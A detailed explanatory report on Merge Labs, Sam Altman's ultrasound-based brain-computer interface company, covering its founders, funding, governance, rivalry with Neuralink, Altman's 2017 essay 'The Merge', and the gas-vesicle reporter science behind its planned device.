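# Merge Labs, Sam Altman's Brain-Computer Interface Company, and Its Leadership

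## What Merge Labs is and who leads it

Merge Labs is an American research company that wants to connect human brains to artificial intelligence without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded it with five other people. It launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors and is still at the research stage. Merge Labs says on its hiring page that its long-term mission is bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

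A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads or alters brain activity so that a person and a computer can exchange signals directly. Press coverage tends to focus on reading brain activity. For instance, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes a BCI as a system for controlling computers with thoughts. Technology for altering brain activity also exists, but it is cruder. *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) cites studies in which people, some of them blind, could recognize letter shapes that researchers traced by electrically stimulating their visual cortex.

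The best-known BCI is the implant made by Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Ashlee Vance described the first patient's surgery in *The Merge*, an article for *LIFE* magazine. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralyzed from the neck down. On 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The threads carry about 1,024 electrodes, which pick up electrical signals from the neurons right next to them. A device the size of a quarter sends those signals wirelessly to a computer, where a decoder, software that estimates what a person intends from recorded brain signals, moves the cursor to where Arbaugh wants it. Buntz reported that by late 2025 Arbaugh was using the implant for about ten hours a day.

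Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*, the most detailed account of the company's launch, describes limits of this kind of implant that matter for what Merge is trying to do. Surgeons usually place an implant in one area of the brain, such as the motor cortex for a patient who wants to move a cursor or a speech area for one who wants to speak. Electrodes work best when they touch the neurons, but the deeper they go, the more they can damage tissue, and scarring then weakens the signal over time. Even the most aggressive designs reach only a few millimeters down. Threads can also move. Some of Arbaugh's pulled back in the weeks after surgery, and he lost usable channels until Neuralink compensated in software.

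Merge's first line of research aims to detect neural activity from farther away, using ultrasound and engineered proteins inside the neurons that would strengthen the signal. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor and Merge co-founder, told Core Memory that the company aims to reach many more neurons than existing devices can, with hardware that is "much less invasive".

Bandwidth is how much information an interface carries between brain and machine per second. Merge wants far more of it than moving a mouse cursor requires. Shapiro told Ike Swetlitz of Bloomberg, in *Sam Altman's Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers* (the figure is in Australian dollars), that higher bandwidth should let people do things that present interfaces do not allow. The company said it was too early to name those things.

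The other term is "less invasive", which people easily confuse with "noninvasive". A noninvasive device, such as a headset, needs no surgery. A less invasive one needs surgery that leaves brain tissue untouched or nearly so. Alicia Shapiro of AiNews, in *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain–Computer Interfaces and Human–AI Interaction* (2026), called Merge's approach noninvasive, but that is at best the long-term hope. According to Core Memory, an early device might sit on the dura, the protective membrane around the brain, and perhaps one day the hardware could move outside the head. Placing a device on the dura requires going through the skull. Mikhail Shapiro told Bloomberg that the goal is not to implant the device in the brain, which is consistent with a device either on the dura or outside the head. Merge plans to begin with medical products and sell to the general public later.

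### How the company came together

The idea came from Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, who already worked together through Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, which verifies people's identity with eye scans. Blania told Core Memory that he had spent recent years talking with Altman and others about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what human minds can do. He came to believe that a device for taking part in AGI mattered as much as AGI itself, and "got obsessed". The three then met BCI researchers and neuroscientists, and Blania concluded that "nothing right now is actually on the path" to what they wanted.

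Sumner Norman, meanwhile, was building ultrasound BCIs at a nonprofit, Forest Neurotech, and had begun to think about a start-up to take the technology further. Around September 2024 Vance, who runs Core Memory, introduced Altman and Norman by text message, knowing that both cared about the future of BCIs. Vance is therefore a minor participant in the story as well as its main chronicler. Altman was interested before the introduction, since Vance says Altman had been talking to him about an external BCI for at least three years before the launch. Vance gives no date for the survey of scientists, which may have started before or after the text messages.

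The public first heard of the company from the *Financial Times*. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds with Machines* dates the report to 12 August 2025. According to Gao and Wang's summary of the report in *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink*, Merge was seeking a valuation of about $850 million, and up to $250 million was likely to come from OpenAI's venture arm. Altman and Blania would be co-founders, but Altman was not expected to work there day to day or to invest his own money. The Debrief wrote that the company had "already reached" the valuation, while Gao and Wang described it as a target.

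Most of the report proved correct. The round raised $252 million, both men are co-founders, and Altman has not appeared in a management role. He was the only founder absent when the others showed Vance around their new headquarters. But the report omitted four of the six founders and gave the impression that OpenAI was nearly the only source of money. OpenAI later described itself as the largest investor in a round led by Bain Capital.

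Altman hinted at what he wanted that same August, when he told reporters at a dinner that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. He added, as Buntz quotes him, "Maybe I want read-only."

In October 2025 the journalist Alex Heath reported, in his newsletter *Sources* and through The Verge, that Altman had recruited Mikhail Shapiro. This was the first public sign that the company would work with ultrasound, and the launch confirmed both points. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves*, described Shapiro as the company's future leader, but at launch he was one of six co-founders with no higher title than the others. Buntz thought the hire suggested a read-only device that would work through the intact skull. At the launch, however, Shapiro also talked about using ultrasound to change brain activity, and the first hardware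 may well sit under the skull. Buntz also noted that the only Merge Labs with a public website that October was an unrelated cryptocurrency venture.

Merge Labs announced itself on 15 January 2026 with a post on its website. On the same day, OpenAI published *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which names six co-founders.

### The six co-founders

Butterfly Network (2026), which makes chip-based ultrasound devices, names the same six people in a joint release with Merge on 1 September 2026, when the two companies signed a licensing agreement. Three of the founders are scientists and three come from technology companies.

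Mikhail Shapiro, a professor of chemical and medical engineering at Caltech, is known for methods of imaging and controlling cells deep inside the body without light. Neuroscientists have long used fluorescent proteins to see what cells are doing and optogenetics, which switches neurons on and off with light, to control them. Because light does not travel far through tissue, Shapiro's lab has been building what he calls "the ultrasound analog of those things". Much of Merge's early technology started in that lab, and some of the people who developed it have joined the company. Shapiro plans to keep teaching at Caltech.

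Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, where they spent the years before Merge building BCIs around ultrasound chips. Norman explained much of the science to Core Memory when Merge launched. Aflalo said in the Butterfly release that Merge's goal was "the fastest and safest path to building the best technology possible". Neither man has said publicly whether he still holds a post at Forest.

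Blania is chief executive of Tools for Humanity, and Herbig leads product and engineering there. Both have said they will keep those jobs, according to Alicia Shapiro, who drew largely on TechCrunch's reporting and wrote her article with help from ChatGPT. Blania helped start the search that led to Merge. He told Core Memory that "there's still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years. Herbig took part in the same search, but his current duties at Merge are not public.

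Altman runs OpenAI and has been the main backer of World. OpenAI lists him among Merge's founders "in a personal capacity". An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg this means he can keep his seat on Merge's board even if he stops being OpenAI's chief executive. His financial interest in Merge is separate from his board seat.

At least four of the six founders have a substantial job elsewhere. The other two, Aflalo and Norman, have no publicly confirmed outside post, so they are the most likely to work at Merge full time, though the company has not said how its founders divide their time.

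### Who runs the company

The best evidence suggests that nobody holds the top job at Merge. Swetlitz reported for Bloomberg at the launch that the company "does not have a president or a chief executive". Company directories contradict this. BCI Intel's *Merge Labs* entry, for example, lists both Altman and Blania in its chief executive field and also gives Blania the title. It cites no source, and the web domain it lists for Merge differs from the one in Butterfly's release. Swetlitz's account deserves much more weight because he was in contact with the company and its investor.

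It is from January, however, and the company could have appointed someone since. Merge has not named a chief executive in any known public statement. The September release is consistent with Bloomberg's report, since it gives the title of Butterfly's spokesman as president, chief executive officer and chairman, but Aflalo's only as "Co-Founder". Merge also tells applicants that everyone at the company has a title of the form "Member of <Role> Staff", so that the best ideas win "regardless of seniority", and that candidates who pass the earlier interviews come in to meet the founders. These details suggest that the founders run the company together, with the scientists closest to the daily work, but this is an inference from titles and quotations.

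It is unclear whether all of Merge's co-founders sit on its board. The company told Bloomberg that its only directors were Altman and the "four other co-founders", but Altman has five co-founders. According to Alicia Shapiro, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the co-founders serve on the board, without saying how many. Either Bloomberg's count is off by one or one founder has no seat, and Merge is not known to have published a list of directors. In both versions, the company has no outside director. OpenAI has the right to send an observer, who attends board meetings but normally has no vote. In January it had not yet picked anyone.

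Merge is small. Core Memory found a couple of dozen employees at its headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has offices and large laboratories. Bloomberg put the staff at fewer than 50, with more hiring planned, and the *Merge Labs* entry on Built In, a job-listing site, gave 32 in mid-2026. Merge has advertised for a "Neuron Whisperer" to grow neurons in culture. It has also advertised for a coordinator to handle the approvals and inspections that animal research requires, so it either runs animal experiments or is preparing to. An advertisement for a *Research Platform Scientist* in San Francisco described a team that builds instruments to speed up the assembly of molecules. Merge is not known to have announced any senior hire since the launch, though an outsider could easily miss one because its job titles are uniform.

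### Forest Neurotech

Forest Neurotech, which Norman and Aflalo came from, is a nonprofit, though Alicia Shapiro calls it a company. It began as a project of Convergent Research, a charity that sets up "focused research organizations", teams that each take on one large scientific problem that Convergent believes existing funding would not cover. Convergent provides them with money, legal help and administration. Norman, Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest.

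Its subject was ultrasound imaging of the brain, much of it aimed at mental health disorders. The resulting device, Forest-1, is now in a British trial. According to BHR Hospitals' *Brain injury survivors reflect on our groundbreaking trial*, the hospital group received £6.5 million for the study in 2025 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. The researchers use Forest-1 to record the brain activity of brain injury survivors.

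Forest's founders left the nonprofit for Merge, a well-funded start-up in the same field. Merge said at the launch that Forest would continue operating and that the two had a "wonderful working relationship". It has not said publicly whether it pays for any of Forest's technology, or who owns what the founders developed at Forest.

Forest's third founder, Biederman, has since started a company too. Constantin (2026), in *'The pieces are finally in place'*, reported in October that his company, Bridge Neurotech, had raised $13.5 million for a wearable ultrasound BCI that needs no surgery. At Forest, Biederman led the work on what Constantin describes as the first miniaturized device of its kind for imaging the human brain. Bridge now competes directly with Merge, with about a twentieth of the money. Of the two, only Bridge is noninvasive in the strict sense. It will license chips from Butterfly,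 as Merge does, and was already enrolling volunteers in California for its first human study.

### The rivalry with Neuralink

Reporters have mostly presented Merge as Altman's answer to Musk because the two men are now open rivals. They helped found OpenAI together, but Musk left after disagreements. Swetlitz notes that Altman was also an investor in Neuralink, Musk's brain-computer interface company.

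They also start from a similar premise. Musk set up Neuralink partly to keep people from becoming obsolete as AI advanced, and Buntz quotes him as saying that humans would "have the option of merging with AI". Altman's hope of thinking a question to ChatGPT is similar, and a month after he described it to reporters, Neuralink's president discussed much the same idea. The companies disagree about method. Neuralink accepts brain surgery to get a clean signal and plans to cover more of the brain by placing implants in several spots. Merge's founders think that ultrasound and proteins will reach the same goal sooner and do less harm.

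When Merge launched, Neuralink was the only major BCI company that had raised more than Merge in a single round, according to PitchBook data that Bloomberg cited. Neuralink is worth far more, though. *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026), an industry newsletter, gave reported valuations of $9 billion for Neuralink and $850 million for Merge.

Neuralink's technology is years ahead of Merge's. Neuralink has had a device in a human brain since January 2024, and patients use its implants to play chess and send messages, while Merge has not shown a working device. Biederman estimates that only about a hundred people have received implanted BCIs of any make, and Merge is relying on the need for surgery to keep that number low.

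## Altman's essay "The Merge" and the company's purpose

Merge Labs shares its name with an idea that Altman set out in a short essay, *The Merge*, in December 2017, eight years before the company's launch. The essay argues that joining with machines is probably the best outcome humans can hope for once AI surpasses them. The company gives a different, more modest reason for its work, and it could deliver everything it promises without solving the problem that worried Altman in 2017.

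### The argument of 2017

Altman begins with a Silicon Valley pastime, guessing the year humans and machines will merge. Most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He writes that people used to call the merge the singularity, but that word implies a single moment, and he expects a gradual process that is hard to notice.

Altman thought the merge was already "a few years in". He wrote that phones told people what to do, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. In his account, the algorithms behind these products pursued their creators' goals in ways that no one person understood any longer. He admitted that he had been "extremely addicted to the internet". People kept improving the AI that was influencing them, and AI helped design better chips for itself, a process he called "co-evolution".

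Altman thinks it "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. Unless people destroy themselves first, he writes, superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces are all "going to happen", and probably sooner than most people think.

Altman's case for merging rests on the premise that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He argues that humans and AI should therefore want to be "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", which makes a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has no further role. Musk used the image before Altman did. Arena's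 *The Silicon Man* quotes a tweet from August 2014, two years before Musk founded Neuralink, in which he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence".

Altman ends by calling for worldwide coordination, which "doesn't happen quickly", though he does not say what countries should agree on.

The merge Altman describes does not require a brain device. He writes that it could mean plugging electrodes into brains, or that everyone could "become really close friends with a chatbot". His argument depends on humans and AI wanting compatible things, but he does not explain how either route would bring that about.

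### What Altman has said since

By early 2024, Altman seldom discussed the merge in public. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, noted this in *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He guessed that Altman found the subject "too much to put on the public's plate".

Altman returned to the idea in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "the merge happens slowly." He imagined that by 2035 the world might go from a breakthrough in materials science one year to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. Many people would live much as before, and some would "plug in". Unlike "The Merge", *The Gentle Singularity* presents the brain interface as a lifestyle choice and leaves out the clash between two species. Altman's plan for a good outcome was now to solve the alignment problem, meaning to make AI systems reliably pursue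 what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Altman had also changed his mind about social media feeds, which he cited in 2017 as evidence that the merge was under way. His 2025 essay calls them "an example of misaligned AI" because they exploit users' short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. On this view, a person can be closely bound to an AI and be worse off for it. He returned to this concern in October 2025, when he discussed why accidental persuasion by AI troubled him more than a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

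Altman's 2025 remarks about implants were about what he would want for himself. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that at the August press dinner where he talked about thinking a question to ChatGPT, he said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain". *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he also confirmed there that OpenAI was funding a brain-interface project. The "read-only" device he thought he might want would pass his thoughts to a machine without altering his brain. That would be a convenient way to use ChatGPT, but it falls well short of human and machine minds becoming one team.

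In 2026 Altman has mostly described AI as something people use and control. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* in April that it will give people "more capability and agency". On 1 May he posted that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The post was about employment, and Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* quotes him dismissing "jobs doomerism" in the same post. Although his wording could also describe Merge Labs, the post is weak evidence of what he thinks about merging.

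In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier AI development when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026), a somewhat more specific proposal than the 2017 appeal for coordination. In September, Altman told an audience that OpenAI was "on team humanity" and that "people should run the future, not AI" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026), whereas the single team he described in 2017 had included AI.

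In the 2017 essay, Altman doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence. His clearest departure from the essay came on 30 November 2026, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

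The proposal keeps part of the old argument, because its limits on AI could loosen as human abilities grow and safety methods improve. On a podcast released six days later, Altman said the limit need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He doesn't mention brain interfaces in either report. If he does have them in mind, Merge Labs would fit his current thinking, because increasing human abilities would let AI advance further.

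### What the company says it is for

Merge Labs describes its purpose in terms of human "ability, agency, and experience", and its mission statement does not mention rivalry with AI or danger from it. OpenAI repeated the mission when it announced its investment and added that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent", an argument that would also justify the mouse or the touchscreen. OpenAI said a brain interface would be "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI".

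Of the founders, Blania holds the view closest to Altman's essay. He told Core Memory that if very capable AI is coming, people must find a way to use it to become more imaginative and creative and to understand more. He considers a device that would allow this as important as AGI itself because it "makes this technology meaningful to us". His concern is that people might get too little out of AI, while Altman in 2017 feared that it would push them aside.

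Norman begins with patients and believes that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so the technology that restores a lost function today will later create new ones "if people want them". Altman's essay, by contrast, claims that brain-machine interfaces are going to happen regardless. Shapiro wants the technology to be safe and accessible for as many people as possible, and described it as something the founders "would want to use" themselves.

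The survival argument does not appear in the mission statement, OpenAI's announcement or the founders' published interviews. This does not prove the founders reject it. Altman, the only founder known to have made it, did not take part in the launch interview, and a company that must begin with medical trials has good reason to talk about patients. Still, the essay explains Altman's interest better than it explains what Merge has committed to do. A device that let paralyzed people speak, and later let healthy people work with AI more fluently, would fulfil the mission even if it did nothing to prevent a conflict between humans and machines.

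### Would merging solve the problem?

Within days of the essay, Alex Hudson argued in a reply on his website that using a technology, or deferring to it, is not merging with it (Hudson, 2017). He wrote that a laser made it easier to measure a gap than a tape did, but it was still a tool. If using tools counted as merging, he argued, the merge had "already started in crows".

The best answer to this is in Ball's essay, which argues that some tools change their users. Before people could write, he says, they could not keep track of their earlier thoughts, so they could not follow long chains of reasoning. Writing changed the mind, and people have been fused with their tools to some degree ever since. This is persuasive, but it weakens Altman's argument. If the merge includes writing, phones and chatbots, it has certainly begun, but there is no reason to expect it to prevent a conflict with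 superhuman AI. A merge that could prevent one would have to be much deeper, and Altman's examples do not show that such a merge has started.

Hudson also noticed that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". People build the machines and can try to give them this goal, but that is the alignment problem again. Solving it would prevent the conflict Altman feared, with or without a merge. Merging without solving it would connect people to machines that do not share their goals.

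More bandwidth between a person and an AI would not by itself make them want the same things. A device that reads the brain could give an AI much more information about what its user wants, and Ball suggests that such a system might articulate a person's desires better than the person can. But Altman's example of social media feeds shows that software can learn people's preferences very well and use that knowledge against them. A device that could also alter brain activity would give such software another way to influence them.

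Naomi Bashkansky takes a more hopeful view, though she has a professional stake in the idea, having left OpenAI in July 2026 for a start-up that trains thought-to-text models. Bashkansky (2026) predicts in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* that in a few years AIs will stop being coworkers that people "desperately try to keep up with" and become a "natural, joyful extension of you". If the AI is part of the user, the two cannot come into conflict. But her description of a working morning in 2027 makes this less reassuring. She glances at some plots, and a model turns her vague reactions into written instructions and sends them to an AI agent. While she makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch appointment leads the agent to decide by itself that a chart needs updating. The software supplies much of the judgment here, so the arrangement is only as safe as the software.

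A merged person may still not keep pace with AI, because a biological brain works at its own speed and an AI with no human part is not limited by it. Hudson thought the real sign of a turning point would be technical progress "with humans out of the loop", and OpenAI is now trying to build an automated AI researcher, though it says the system will stay connected to people. Altman has predicted that by late 2028 data centers could contain more cognitive capacity than exists outside them, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. In July he went further, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Blania expects Merge's work to take many years. If both men are right, the device will arrive well after the AI it was meant to help people live with.

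Ball concedes much of this. He writes that "we have no idea" whether such technologies will let people keep pace, but that humans "may well lose our primacy if we do not try". His case depends on his view that the alternative, hard limits on AI, would require governments to police software everywhere in the world, with unprecedented surveillance and coercion. Altman and Brockman now favor limits of some kind, but their proposal does not address this objection because it does not specify who would check that labs comply.

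A more limited version of the survival argument is more plausible. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. A good interface might help people monitor more capable models if the main obstacle is how fast people can take in information. It would help much less if the main obstacle is understanding that information, just as a mathematician can read a proof in an hour but need months to follow it.

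The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the goal itself. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, an article for *The Nation*, Torres (2026) argues that merging would replace humanity with "digital posthumans", minds that exist only as software, and that the rich would keep this afterlife for themselves. Torres relies on a 2016 interview in which Altman said that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and added "I'd love that". However, the 2017 essay does not mention uploading, and Merge's device would leave the brain in place. Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants, which improve human life without turning people into something else, and Merge's medical products seem to belong with them. But if Norman is right about the continuum, the same hardware could change from the kind of device Torres accepts into the kind Torres objects to, and it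 would be hard to tell when.

Torres agrees with Altman that the merge has begun, and considers this the danger. Torres argues that students are handing their critical thinking over to chatbots and might experience losing access as something like reversible brain damage. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to generate an entire assignment, about two-thirds raised their hands. That suggests the practice is common, but it does not measure how many students do it or what they lose by it.

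Shapiro wants the technology to reach as many people as possible, but wide access would not keep those who refuse it from being left out. Ball, who supports merging, expects people who merge to outcompete the rest, "perhaps comically so", and doubts that markets alone would leave anyone a real choice. Although he dislikes early regulation, he concludes that governments will eventually have to protect those who opt out.

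The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) raises the possibility that merging could lead people to fuse with one another, leaving fewer separate beings and perhaps eventually only one. Altman and his admirers assume instead that it will produce ever more humans and machines, all on one team. The support for the fusion scenario comes mostly from fiction, such as Greg Egan's story "Closer", in which two lovers merge into a single digital entity. Fiction can show that an outcome is conceivable without making it likely. Altman's hope that "all members care about the well-being of everyone else" also assumes that there will still be separate members.

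## How the ultrasound and protein interface is meant to work

Merge Labs has disclosed little about its interface beyond the plan to combine ultrasound with proteins in neurons. The founders' papers, many of them from Shapiro's lab, are the best guide to the rest.

The disclosures and papers together suggest a four-step system. Neurons receive new genes and use them to build a protein, the molecular reporter. When a neuron becomes active, the protein reflects sound differently. A device outside the brain tissue sends in ultrasound and records the echoes. A decoder then interprets the echoes. Researchers have tested parts of this in cells, mice, monkeys and people, but no known experiment has combined all four steps.

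### What ultrasound can read without the proteins

Functional ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. A probe sends out rapid pulses of sound, and the echoes from moving blood show how much blood is in each part of the image. Active neurons need more oxygen, so nearby vessels widen and bring in more blood, which the probe detects.

This makes the method slow. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, but the blood takes one to two seconds to respond (Zhang, 2026, *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*). Current systems take a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from the blood's response.

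In 2021, Norman, Shapiro and their colleagues showed that images of this slow signal in monkeys revealed whether an animal was about to move left or right, and whether it would use its eyes or its hand. Griggs, Norman and colleagues then decoded planned movements live in two rhesus macaques, in *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (2023).

The team opened the skull over each monkey's left posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps plan movements, and placed the probe above the dura. The monkey saw a target, remembered where it was and, after a delay, moved its eyes there. After 100 correct trials, the monkey instead kept its eyes on the center of the screen, and the decoder determined the direction of the move from the last three images of the delay, which covered about a second and a half of blood flow.

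With two targets, where chance is 50%, accuracy averaged 75% for one monkey and 62% for the other. With eight targets, where chance is 12.5%, the better monkey reached 45% in one session. The other monkey did much worse. Even with help from earlier sessions, the decoder's predictions for it were off by 71 degrees on average, compared with 90 for random guesses. Zhang's review mentions accuracy above 70% for eight directions, but only for recordings that researchers analyzed afterwards.

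These numbers imply very low bandwidth. By a standard formula that assumes all errors are equally likely, choosing correctly among eight options 45% of the time conveys about half a bit per attempt, less than one reliable yes-or-no answer. Griggs and colleagues consider this performance comparable to that of EEG, which records from the scalp and needs no surgery.

The decoder's stability was more impressive. In the 45% session, it started from data recorded 42 days earlier. Decoders for electrodes inside the brain usually need retraining every day because the electrodes don't keep recording from the same neurons. With ultrasound, the team could align that day's image of the blood vessels with an old one in under a minute. The most useful signals for eye movements came from 5 to 9 millimeters below the brain's surface, deeper than many electrodes reach.

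The blood signal may contain some faster information. Griggs and colleagues cite experiments in which images taken 100 times a second showed changes in blood flow spreading through the cortex within about 10 milliseconds. Their own equipment could not do this in real time. They also note that some uses, such as tracking signs of psychiatric illness, do not need speed.

### Proteins that change the echo

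A molecular reporter could show brain activity without measuring blood. Norman told Core Memory that Merge wants reporters that show what a cell is doing "with much higher fidelity than ultrasound by itself". He did not name one, but Shapiro's lab is known for gas vesicles, so they are the obvious candidate.

Gas vesicles are hollow protein shells, roughly 100 nanometers across, that some aquatic microbes build to help them float. The air inside is much lighter and easier to compress than tissue, so the shells reflect ultrasound strongly. Jin and Shapiro, in their part of *Protein engineering* (2026), date the use of gas vesicles in ultrasound to 2014.

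The next task was to make animal cells build the shells. Farhadi, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Ultrasound imaging of gene expression in mammalian cells*, reworked a cluster of eleven bacterial genes until mammalian cells produced gas vesicles. Ultrasound could then detect the cells even when they made up less than 0.5% of the volume. Hurt, Buss and colleagues (2023), in *Genomically mined acoustic reporter genes for real-time in vivo monitoring of tumors*, searched other microbes for better versions of the genes. The version they found for mammalian cells gave a signal 38 times as strong, and they used it to follow tumors in mice.

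Those reporters show where cells are and which genes they have switched on. To track a neuron's firing, a reporter has to produce an echo that changes when the neuron fires. Calcium is a useful trigger because it rushes into a neuron during each impulse. Jin, Lakshmanan and colleagues built a gas vesicle that responds to calcium (*Ultrasonic reporters of calcium for deep tissue imaging of cellular signals*, 2023).

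Their design uses a protein called GvpC, which sits on the outside of the shell and stiffens it. The team added parts to GvpC that change shape when they bind calcium, weakening GvpC's hold on the shell. The shell then buckles more easily under sound, which distorts the echo in a way that ordinary tissue does not. Calcium raised this signal 4.7-fold with purified protein and by more than 170% inside mammalian cells.

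*Acoustic Biosensors for Noninvasive Imaging of Molecular Processes* (Jin, 2024) reports using the sensor to image calcium signals deep in the mouse brain through the intact skull. This is the closest known precedent for what Merge wants to build. However, a drug triggered those signals by activating a particular receptor, and detecting them is much easier than following neurons that fire many times a second.

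Speed may be the hardest problem for these sensors. Ultrasound can take a measurement about every millisecond, but that doesn't help if the protein responds slowly. *Ultrasonic Reporter of Kinase Activity* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related sensor for the enzyme protein kinase A. The researchers tested the sensor as purified protein and in cultured cells. Its signal took two to three hours to appear and about eight to reach its maximum. The enzyme had finished acting on the sensor well before that, and the delay came from GvpC slowly detaching from the shell.

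Yang and colleagues write that their calcium sensor works by a similar detachment of GvpC. The sensor may not take hours to respond, because binding calcium is a different reaction, but the shared mechanism is a reason for caution about its speed. A reporter that responds more slowly than blood flow would identify active cells more directly, but it wouldn't make the interface faster. Yang and colleagues suggest that a design in which GvpC never fully detaches could respond more quickly.

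### Getting the genes into neurons

Merge will not say how its proteins would reach the brain. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, with good reason given the work in Shapiro's lab. Gas vesicles take several genes to build, and a cell that receives those genes can keep making the vesicles.

*A Viral Toolkit for Ultrasound Imaging of Cellular Activity and Gene Expression* (Shivaei, 2025) describes how the lab did this in mice. The usual carrier for brain gene therapy is AAV, a small virus with little room for cargo, so Shivaei split the genes among three versions of it and injected them into the brain. In one experiment, Shivaei attached the genes to switches that neurons turn on during intense activity, and the ultrasound signal from the hippocampus changed when the mice had seizures. *Ultrasound imaging of in situ transcriptional activity in opaque tissue* (Shivaei, Cheung and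 colleagues) reports that the animals tolerated the genes well and that imaging continued for over a month.

The experiment shows that living neurons can make gas vesicles. The method is far too slow for reading thoughts, because a neuron must switch on the genes and build the shells before the echo changes. It can show that a seizure happened, but it cannot follow individual impulses.

A human brain is also about 3,000 times as heavy as a mouse's. According to Core Memory, no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through it, and the amount needed for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Direct injection reaches only the tissue around the needle. The Caltech thesis *Acoustically Targeted Gene Delivery for Non-Invasive Neuroengineering* describes viruses bred to enter the brain where ultrasound is aimed. They worked well in rodents, and the project extended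 its search for suitable viruses to monkeys. This method would suit an interface for one region, but it doesn't solve the problem of reaching the whole brain.

The immune system is another obstacle. Many people already have antibodies against AAV, and a first dose usually produces more, which makes a second dose difficult. Gas vesicle proteins come from microbes, so the immune system might also attack neurons that make them. The absence of obvious harm in mice over a month is weak evidence of safety in a person over decades.

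Regulators would have to consider the genes and the device together. A paralyzed patient might reasonably accept a permanent genetic change in return for speech or movement. The same change would be much harder to justify for a healthy customer who wants a better way to use AI.

### How deep the device could see

Norman says that ultrasound can see "huge swaths, if not the entire brain" and that it "preserves resolution to a hundred microns", or a tenth of a millimeter. Ultrasound can do either, but doing both at once is much harder.

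An ordinary ultrasound image cannot show details much smaller than one wavelength. The wavelength is the speed of sound, about 1,540 meters per second in soft tissue, divided by the frequency. At 15 megahertz (MHz), or 15 million cycles per second, it is about 0.1 millimeters, which matches Norman's figure. But tissue absorbs high frequencies faster. Sound typically loses 0.5 decibels per centimeter for each megahertz. To return an echo from 5 centimeters deep, it travels 10 centimeters in total, so at 15 MHz it loses 0.5 × 15 × 10, or 75 decibels.

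| Frequency | Wavelength | Echo loss from 1.5 cm deep | Echo loss from 5 cm deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MHz | 0.10 mm | 22.5 dB | 75 dB |
| 5 MHz | 0.31 mm | 7.5 dB | 25 dB |
| 2 MHz | 0.77 mm | 3 dB | 10 dB |

A 75-decibel loss leaves about one thirty-millionth of the power, while a 10-decibel loss leaves a tenth. A 2 MHz system could therefore image deep into the brain, but its smallest detail would be about 7.5 times as wide as at the higher frequency. A cube of that width holds roughly 400 times as many neurons. The monkey experiments fit this pattern, using 15.6 MHz to reach a depth of about 2 centimeters with a resolution of 0.1 millimeters.

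Resolution also depends on the probe's width. Far from the probe, the narrowest possible beam is about as wide as the wavelength times the depth, divided by the probe's width. At 2 MHz, a probe as wide as the one in the monkey study (13 millimeters) would have a resolution of only about 3 millimeters at a depth of 5 centimeters. A wider probe would have finer resolution but would need a larger opening in the skull.

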